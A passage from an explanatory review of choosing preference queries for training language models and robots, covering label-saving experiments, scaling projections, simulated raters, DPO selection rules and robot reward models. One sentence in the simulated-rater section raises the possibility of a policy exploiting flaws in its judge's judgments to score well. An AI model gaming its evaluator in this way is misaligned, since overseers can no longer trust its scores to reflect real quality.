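where p is the reward model's probability that the rater would prefer Y. A positive signal makes the policy more likely to write Y, and a negative one makes it less likely. The program processes each pair in both orders, so if p is 0.7, Y gets a signal of 0.2 and Y′ gets −0.2. A second term in the update keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent weights.

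Policies trained in this continuous way tend to improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. If ε is 0.05, the signals in the example become 0.25 and −0.15, so the policy moves towards good responses more strongly than away from bad ones.

They don't explain why this works. One plausible reason is that making a bad response less likely doesn't determine what the policy writes instead, so many such updates could push it towards text that nobody has judged. Lowering the learning rate or going back to a version from before the collapse also avoided the problem, but gave worse results than the nudge.

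### How much comes from choosing the questions?

The tenfold saving combines several changes. Asghari and colleagues tested four algorithms, which separate some of them:

| Algorithm | Which model writes the responses | When training happens | How the program picks a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original model | After all the labels are in | At random |
| Periodic | The most recently retrained policy | From scratch after every 25,600 labels | At random |
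| Online | The current policy | After every 64 labels | At random from 16 responses |
| Information-directed | The current policy | After every 64 labels | Highest variance among 16 responses |

Comparing the online and information-directed algorithms comes closest to isolating the effect of how questions are chosen. The information-directed reward model also has a slightly more complex final stage, but adding one to the other algorithms didn't help them. The Weekly Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, reports that the learning curves for periodic and online training both improved on offline training, but neither caught up with the information-directed system. Choosing questions by disagreement therefore beat random selection in this experiment, with the same update schedule and the same number of responses to choose from.

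It is less clear how many labels this choice saved on its own. Asghari and colleagues plot all four curves, but the tenfold figure compares offline training with the full information-directed system. Part of that gain comes from fresh responses and frequent updates, and part from changes unrelated to labels. For example, the online algorithms, unlike offline training, use the nudge and train the policy on the best and worst of the 16 responses, as judged by the reward model.

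Offline training is also a weak baseline, since Ziegler and colleagues had found by 2019 that continuing to collect labels as the policy changed could help. The periodic algorithm is closer to what labs do, but it first retrained after 25,600 labels. By then, the information-directed system had already passed the performance that offline training reached with 200,000. A lab that retrained more often would probably save fewer labels by switching to the information-directed system.

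Even so, a tenfold saving would be worthwhile. Labels for OpenAI's summaries took nearly two minutes each, and at that rate 180,000 fewer labels would save about 5,700 hours of work.

### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that with a million labels, their system would match offline training on a billion. They fitted the same kind of curve to both methods:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b).

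Here w is the win rate, the average probability that the rater prefers the trained model's response to the original model's, and n is the number of labels. The win rate is one half when n equals a, and rises towards 1 as n increases. The exponent b sets how quickly it rises. If b is 0.1, ten times as many labels cut the remaining losses by about a fifth.

Write a₁ and b₁ for the information-directed system and a₂ and b₂ for offline training. Setting the two win rates equal gives the number of offline labels needed to match n chosen ones:

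N = a₂ (n/a₁)^(b₁/b₂).

The saving, N/n, is proportional to n^(b₁/b₂ − 1). It stays constant as labels are added if the exponents are equal, but keeps growing if b₁ is even slightly larger. The table starts from a tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and shows what different values of b₁/b₂ would imply.

| b₁/b₂ | Saving at 20,000 labels | Saving at 1 million labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 times | 10 times |
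| 1.1 | 10 times | 15 times |
| 1.5 | 10 times | 71 times |
| 2.0 | 10 times | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 10 times | 1,000 times |

A small difference in the exponents, such as 0.11 against 0.10, would turn a tenfold saving into a fifteenfold one. The thousandfold projection requires b₁ to be more than twice b₂ and both curves to hold far outside the data. The experiment had only 200,000 training prompts with one question each, so the projection extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment.

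The shape of the curve is also doubtful, because it assumes that both methods would eventually win every comparison. For some prompts, such as the one about sentiment, the original model may already give the best possible answer, so training could not raise the win rate much above 50%. If a tenth of the prompts were like this, the overall win rate could not exceed about 95%. In the 2024 experiments, every method's win rate seemed to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their reward models.

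The projected reduction in labels could be too small or too large if performance levels off. If offline training levelled off early, even a billion labels might not let it catch up, but the reduction could be far smaller than projected if the information-directed system levelled off before a million labels. The measured tenfold reduction is good evidence about the simulation, but the thousandfold figure depends mostly on which curve is used for the projection.

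### A model in place of the rater

The 2026 system sent all its questions to the reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, not to people. Asghari and colleagues chose a reward model much larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy so that its preferences would be too complex for the policy to copy easily, as human preferences may be.

At least in the 2024 version, the simulated rater wasn't unrealistically consistent. When asked the same question twice, it gave the same answer only 62% of the time on average, about what one would expect if it chose its likelier answer 74% of the time. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare questioning it to questioning a pool of people who disagree.

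But the simulated rater's noise followed the logistic choice model exactly, and the learner assumed the same model. Real raters also misread, get tired and favour longer answers. The same simulated rater then judged the final responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit flaws in its judgments would have scored well. In Zhou and Bıyık's test with crowd workers' labels, described earlier, choosing questions improved none of the five methods.

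Unlike a person, a simulated rater also answers every question equally fast. In a second example, the prompt is a question about why the US government restricted private gold holdings in 1933. The pair with the lowest variance is two nearly identical sentences, while the pair with the highest variance is two long answers that reach the same conclusion with different supporting arguments. A person would need much longer to compare the long answers, so a tenth of the labels might take more than a tenth of the time. Asghari and colleagues didn't measure how hard the chosen questions were, although the Stanford group had done so for its robots.

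### Random selection in online DPO

Other recent experiments have found no advantage. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using labels from other AI models. Their active rule first picked the prompts on which the policy's responses were least predictable, then the response pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, a score based on how much more likely a response has become since training started.

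Compared with choosing pairs at random, this rule did not consistently improve win rate, and each round of selecting, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long. Its one clear benefit was stability. When Gemma 2B trained on harmlessness with one of the judges, random selection lowered its scores on general ability tests by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed, while active selection left the scores almost unchanged. The differences were much smaller for the stronger models.

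Oh and colleagues suggest that pretrained models need so little adjustment that almost any sample of their responses works. This fits the results of Ziegler and colleagues, who gained little from extra labels for simple changes of style. A better starting point can also reduce the need for labels. *RewardUQ* (2026) concludes that most earlier work on uncertainty in reward models would have benefited from starting with models already tuned for reward modelling.

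However, the experiment provides little evidence about ensemble disagreement. A policy can write very different responses to a prompt, such as a request for a poem, even when the reward is well known. When two responses differ greatly in implicit reward, the label is easy to predict. Neither the variety of responses nor the difference in implicit reward measures how much one would learn about the reward from a label.

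### When a large gap is more useful than an uncertain answer

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared selection rules on a different task, building a dataset to train other models. Thirty open models of various sizes answered each prompt, a rule based on an ensemble's uncertainty selected two of the responses, and a large language model judged them. The researchers then used each dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much each dataset raised the average benchmark score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

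| How the rule picks two responses | Gain for the fine-tuned model | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Widest uncertainty about the choice | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best and worst under two draws from the belief | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

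The rule that selected pairs with the widest uncertainty, similar to the one in the DeepMind system, did worse than random selection for fine-tuning. For reward modelling the two were about level, because they differed by less than 0.02, which Melikidze and colleagues treat as noise. Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, did worse than random selection on both measures. It tends to pick two strong responses, but DPO learns more from a strong response paired with a weak one. The two rules that selected pairs with large gaps between the responses did much better. Fine-tuning on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by these rules produced a better model than fine-tuning on 60,000 chosen at random.

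A judge's choice between a strong and a weak response is easy to predict. If a reward model gives one answer a 95% probability, the label can carry at most 0.29 bits of information. So the benefit for DPO probably comes less from what the label reveals about the reward than from the pair itself, which shows the policy what to imitate and what to avoid. The last row of the table supports this. The method there needs no labels, because it assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters writes better responses than one with 0.6 billion. It had the highest average for fine-tuning, mostly because of one chat benchmark, but it did badly for reward modelling and with two other training methods.

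A difference in method may explain why these results differ from the DeepMind ones. DPO uses the same pair to learn what people prefer and to show the policy a contrast. The DeepMind system can use different pairs. It asks the rater about the pair on which its reward estimates disagree, and it also trains the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses, which need no label because the reward model ranks them. Asghari and colleagues report that none of the methods they tried without a reward model came close. Nobody has tested whether using separate pairs explains the difference, and Melikidze and colleagues also had much larger gaps to choose from because they used a mixture of thirty models rather than a single policy.

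### Asking about the answers still in doubt

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object to the usual uncertainty rules for a different reason. Suppose a program estimates that response A is better than B by 3, give or take 2. It is unsure how much better A is, but it already knows which one people prefer. For another pair, the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.8, so either response could be the better one. A rule that looks for the widest uncertainty asks about the first pair. Zhao and Jun's rule asks about the second, because it maximises

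width − |estimated difference|,

where the width is the "give or take" figure. The score is −1 for the first pair and 0.6 for the second. A negative score means that the preferred response is already settled.

They prove that this can save many labels in a simple case with d unrelated questions, all but one of which have a clear answer. If the reward difference on the hard question is a small number ε, a standard rule that reduces the widest uncertainty needs a number of labels roughly proportional to d/ε², because it keeps selecting the easy questions too. Their rule needs roughly d + 1/ε². With 100 questions and an ε of 0.1, the standard rule needs 10,000 labels and theirs needs 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

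In their main experiment, Zhao and Jun used comparisons that crowdworkers had already made for Anthropic. They froze a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and trained only a linear reward on its features. This is close to the Berkeley set-up, but with learned features instead of hand-made ones. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on comparisons chosen by their rule predicted held-out choices better than those trained using random selection or four other active rules. They then used the reward models to pick the best of eight responses to new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and those made using Zhao and Jun's rule had higher average scores than those of every alternative, but some of the differences were within the margin of error.

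The rule suits their goal of predicting every choice correctly, including choices between nearly equal responses. But a wrong prediction on such a pair does little harm to a policy. People also find these pairs hard to judge, which is why the Stanford group moved towards easier questions. Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from pairs with clear differences. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the language model trained with it.

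### Released models

None of these papers reports that a lab has used uncertainty to choose the comparisons for a released model. Asghari and colleagues describe only an experiment. In 2024, Dwaracherla and colleagues wrote that RLHF systems typically sampled both responses from the language model without any selection. Among the open models that Melikidze and colleagues describe, Zephyr, Tulu 3 and Olmo 2 were trained on pairs chosen by applying one fixed strategy to every prompt, and Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 were trained on pairs of responses from a larger and a smaller model.

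## What did robotics do once it had large models and large datasets?

Robotics researchers began to get most of their comparisons without asking people. Robometer, a general reward model released in March 2026, learned from pairs of recorded trajectories in which the better one was already known. In other systems, including the one that selects its questions most carefully, a vision-language model answers the questions. People still give small amounts of feedback when a robot has to change how it does a task, but in the recent systems they mostly judge every attempt or choose what to comment on.

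### Starting from a trained policy

The simulated robots in the 2017 lab experiments had to learn to act from scratch. Many robots now start with a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Researchers train these models on large collections of recordings, mostly of people operating robots. The models often still need further training for a particular task. On one robot arm, the pretrained policy π0.5 failed every attempt to put a cube on a plate until researchers had trained it on 100 demonstrations of that task. Once a policy can do the task at all, people have sensible behaviour to judge from the first question.

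Reward models can also be pretrained. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022), from Stanford, trained a reward model on earlier tasks so that a new task would need only a few answers.

The other new tool is the vision-language model, a network trained on images and text. Given pictures of two attempts, it can pick the one closer to the goal, so it can answer queries in place of a person.

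### Where Robometer's comparisons come from

Earlier general reward models for robots learned mainly from successful demonstrations. If a demonstration has T frames, frame t gets a progress score of t/T. This scoring doesn't work for failed attempts. If a robot lifts a mug, drops it and reaches for it again, nobody can easily say how much progress each frame shows. A comparison avoids this problem because it only requires knowing that a successful attempt is better than a failed one.

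Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOMETER*, collected just over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. A program builds three kinds of comparison from them:

- It pairs a better attempt at a task with a worse one, such as a success with a failure.
- It pairs attempts at two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The attempt that matches the instruction is better.
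- It takes a successful attempt and plays part of it backwards, so the robot seems to undo its work. The forward version is better.

The program makes new comparison pairs throughout training, 64 in each of 6,500 steps, so the model saw about 416,000 pairs. No one answered a query about any of them. The recordings did come with some human judgement, including scores that people had given to other robots' attempts. The researchers also watched ten trajectories from each source to find out when the task was really finished, which took about two minutes per source.

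Robometer fine-tunes a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters to predict which of two videos shows the task done better, how much progress each frame of the first video shows, and whether the task is complete. At deployment, the progress estimate serves as the reward, so the comparisons affect the reward indirectly, by training the network that produces all three predictions.

Robometer processes both videos together and predicts the choice directly. The 2017 methods instead used the Bradley-Terry model, which computes the probability of a choice from the difference between two rewards. When Liang and colleagues tried that older approach, their model ranked attempts much less accurately.

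### How well it works

The main test used new recordings from three universities, in scenes not in the training data. For each task, the model ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts. The score, called Kendall's tau, is the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked wrongly. Robometer scored 0.64, and the best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so both the method and the larger dataset seem to have helped.

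A version trained only to predict progress scored 0.31. Adding comparisons without failed attempts raised the score to 0.54, and including failed attempts raised it to 0.64.

The result was less clear on RoboReward's own benchmark. A version of Robometer trained on RoboReward's data had a smaller average error than the RoboReward model of the same size (0.75 against 0.85 on a five-point scale), but a RoboReward model twice as large did better, at 0.67.

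Liang and colleagues also used the rewards to train real robots. One arm had to move a bowl from a dish rack to a table, which its pretrained policy managed 20% of the time. After about 40 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 11 of 20 with RoboReward's. RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and taught the robot the wrong behavior. On a two-step task, putting corn in a pot, then adding the lid, Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward brought no improvement. Twenty trials is a small number, but the gap on the second task is wide.

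### Does Robometer choose its comparisons?

Robometer doesn't select comparisons actively. The program picks one of the three kinds of comparison, then samples trajectories that fit it, without checking how uncertain the model is about the answer. Active querying reduces the number of answers needed, but here getting more answers takes no extra effort.

The mixture still matters. Liang and colleagues removed one kind of comparison at a time and repeated the ranking test:

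| Comparisons in training | Ranking score |
|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.64 |
| Without better and worse attempts at the same task | 0.59 |
| Without attempts at different tasks | 0.56 |
| Without reversed videos | 0.48 |

The researchers chose these kinds by thinking about the mistakes a robot makes while practising, such as undoing its own progress. The AI labs did something similar when they decided which models' responses to label.

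Robometer also learns something different from what the Berkeley program was trying to learn. Its comparisons concern questions with one right answer for everyone, such as whether a bowl has reached the table. They can't resolve a disagreement between two owners about how fast the arm should move.

### When a model answers the questions

Using a machine's answers in place of a person's saves effort only if the answers are right. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, asks a general vision-language model which of two images better achieves a written goal. Liang and colleagues tested it with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini on their new recordings, using the quality labels assigned when the recordings were made. This is close to a check against human judgement, although nobody compared each pair by eye. When the two attempts differed in quality, RL-VLM-F matched the labels only 55.5% of the time, barely better than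 chance, while Robometer matched them 82.5% of the time. Part of the gap probably arose because RL-VLM-F saw only the last frame of each attempt.

In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) got better answers by having the model describe each image separately before comparing them and encouraging it to abstain when unsure. They tested five models on pairs of frames from successful demonstrations, counting the later frame as better. When the frames were at most five apart, the models abstained 76% of the time, and 62% of the answers they gave were right. When the frames were more than 30 apart, the models abstained 28% of the time, and their answers were almost always right. This test measures whether a model can detect progress, which is easier than agreeing with a person about which of two finished attempts is better.

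An abstention wastes a query, and queries to a large model are slow. In SPEAR each one took about 30 seconds, several times longer than a contractor needed for an Atari clip in 2017. Wu and colleagues therefore brought back active querying. They score each pair by

chance that the model answers × information gain,

and then choose a varied batch from the high-scoring pairs. A small network learns to predict the first factor from earlier answers and abstentions. If a question offers 0.4 bits but has a 20% chance of an answer, it scores 0.08. One that offers 0.2 bits with an 80% chance scores 0.16, so the program asks that one first.

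To test the rule, they trained a simulated arm to open a drawer, with a program imitating the vision-language models' abstentions and mistakes:

| How the program picks pairs | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| At random | 14% |
| By information gain | 21% |
| By the chance of an answer | 70% |
| By both | 81% |

Most of the improvement came from avoiding questions that the labeller couldn't answer. A second experiment, with a real vision-language model, supports this. SPEAR needed 960 queries to reach 30% success on the drawer task, while a version of RL-VLM-F with random queries needed 1,640. Excluding abstentions, the totals were 676 and 729 answers. Each of SPEAR's answers was therefore only slightly more useful, and SPEAR needed fewer queries mainly because the model answered a larger share of them.

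The first experiment may exaggerate the effect. The simulated labeller answered more often and more accurately when the true rewards were further apart, and this clear pattern made answerable questions easier to identify. Results on one task also varied a lot between runs. However, a real robot later learned three tasks with SPEAR, using 500 to 720 machine-labelled comparisons for each.

### Steering a policy with 150 judgements

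A person may want a robot to do a familiar task differently, for example by lifting an object higher to clear an obstacle. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, start with a pretrained policy and repeat four steps:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts.
2. The user picks the ones they like best, by default the top 40% of those that succeeded.
3. The policy trains on the chosen attempts and, separately, on all the successful attempts so far.
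4. A technique called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the difference between the two, and the robot uses the result for its next batch.

In idealised form, the fourth step gives each trajectory τ a new probability proportional to

p(τ) × (p(τ | chosen) / p(τ))^w.

When w is 1, the policy imitates the chosen attempts. Rho and colleagues set w to 5. A movement that is twice as common among the chosen attempts as it is overall then gets 32 times its former weight, before rescaling. This lets the policy go beyond anything the user has seen. If the user picks the higher lifts in each batch, the next batch contains even higher lifts.

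Three batches of 50 attempts on a real robot arm raised the average maximum height of a cube from 10.7 to 19.8 cm. In a separate experiment, five batches of 30 cut the task time from 19.8 to 10.8 seconds. The success rate stayed above 90% for most of the training.

The program doesn't select any queries, since the user judges the whole batch. This is an efficient way to ask. Picking 20 attempts out of 50 can convey up to 45 bits, whereas sorting the same 50 into 25 pairs and comparing each pair could convey at most 25. Choosing which attempts to show would save little time, because the robot would still need about 27 to 50 minutes to make 150 attempts at 11 to 20 seconds each.

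Height and speed are easy to measure, and in some of the simulations a program did the ranking. The experiments therefore show how far a few judgements can move a policy, but not how well the method captures preferences that are hard to measure. The method also depends on the starting policy, because the user has little to choose between if all the attempts look alike. In simulation, a policy trained on demonstrations with lifts of 12.5 to 17.5 cm reached about 24 cm and still succeeded more than 85% of the time. Another, trained on lifts of 14 to 16 cm, reached only about 20 cm, and its success rate fell to roughly half.

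### Letting the person pick the moment

*PreferenceFlow* (Tang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gets comparisons from human corrections. A person watches a robot try to insert a plug and takes over when it goes wrong. For each short stretch of human control, the program generates the movement the robot would have made from the same starting point and marks the human's movement as better. A small model learns from these pairs and adjusts the policy's movements as the robot acts, while the policy stays fixed.

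People corrected the robot in 50 episodes of each of four tasks, taking control for 2 to 5 seconds per episode, or about two to four minutes per task. Training on these corrections as comparisons raised the robot's successes from 138 to 181 out of 200 trials. Retraining the policy to imitate the same corrections gave 169 successes, so most of the benefit came from the corrections and a smaller part from treating them as comparisons.

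The person steps in where the robot needs help, much as Anthropic's crowdworkers looked for weak points in a chatbot. The data therefore isn't random, even though no program decides what to ask. A selection rule would have to use the model's uncertainty to find the moments when the robot needs help, so it could miss those when the robot is confidently wrong.

### Putting the preference into words

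A single choice between two long attempts can be hard to interpret. For example, in one attempt a robot serves toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while in another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lets people name their own criteria, such as speed or carefulness, and say which attempt is better on each. For the toast task, people gave 1,477 labels on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 names for criteria. The reward model takes the name of a criterion as part of its input, so a user can later request a different balance of criteria from the same policy.

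Each label took less time than an overall judgement because people watched a pair once and then answered about five questions on it. Across four real tasks, the method beat the next best by an average of 38 percentage points. In simulation, Torne and colleagues also gave the ordinary method the same number of labels. There, the new method was much better at placing a nut on a peg quickly but only slightly better at rearranging objects. They describe active selection as complementary to their work, citing the 2017 Berkeley paper. Their own way of getting more from each pair is closer to Basu and colleagues' feature questions.

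In *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for personalised robots, the user states each preference directly, such as "orient the handle outward", so no comparisons are needed. The benchmark has 312 simulated tasks and 37 individual preferences. People recorded one demonstration of each basic skill and reviewed the generated data, and 15 of them rated how realistic it was, but nobody answered a pairwise query. Current policies mostly failed to follow preferences they hadn't trained on. Training on demonstrations helped, though policies still struggled to combine preferences or handle conflicts between them.

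Such demonstrations need to be labelled with the preference they show, and a model can do this too. In *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model learned to recognise styles such as gripping an object high or low, then labelled simulated demonstrations of new tasks with 96.4% accuracy. This accuracy was measured against labels from the scripts that generated the demonstrations, not labels from people. Recognising a named style is also easier than deciding which style someone would like.

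Li and colleagues leave out preferences that a robot would have to infer from past behaviour and those that people can't express in language. Comparisons are most useful for these preferences. A person might need to answer twenty questions if they only know that a movement looks wrong, but not if they can say "keep further from the vase".

### Has robotics dropped active querying?

| System | What people provided | How the system got its comparisons |
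|---|---|---|
| Robometer | No new answers | Sampled at random within three kinds |
| SPEAR | No answers; a vision-language model gave them | Selected by information gain and the chance of an answer |
| PrefPI | 150 judged attempts to change height or speed | The user judged every attempt |
| PreferenceFlow | 50 episodes with corrections per task | The person decided when to step in |
| Freeform Preference Learning | 1,477 labels on 295 pairs for the toast task | People compared recorded attempts on criteria they named |
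| LIBERO-PeRM | No comparisons | The user stated the preference |

Robotics still uses active querying, but these systems don't support the idea that it now uses bulk data for the general model and chosen questions for the individual. PrefPI comes closest to fitting a general policy to one person, but it doesn't choose its questions. SPEAR does, but its questions are about progress on a task and a machine answers them. The chosen questions in Asghari and colleagues' language-model system were similarly answered by a simulated rater.

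Six systems are too few to represent the whole field, and research on choosing questions has continued alongside them. Bıyık helped supervise Robometer, which samples its pairs at random, and in the same year co-wrote the paper on PreferenceEKF, which picks each question by information gain. The two approaches are consistent if the choice depends on how much effort an answer takes, because Robometer's answers came with the recordings, while PreferenceEKF is meant for a person with limited patience. But none of these studies started with a general reward model like Robometer and tested whether asking the robot's owner twenty chosen questions improved the robot's behavior more than asking twenty random ones.
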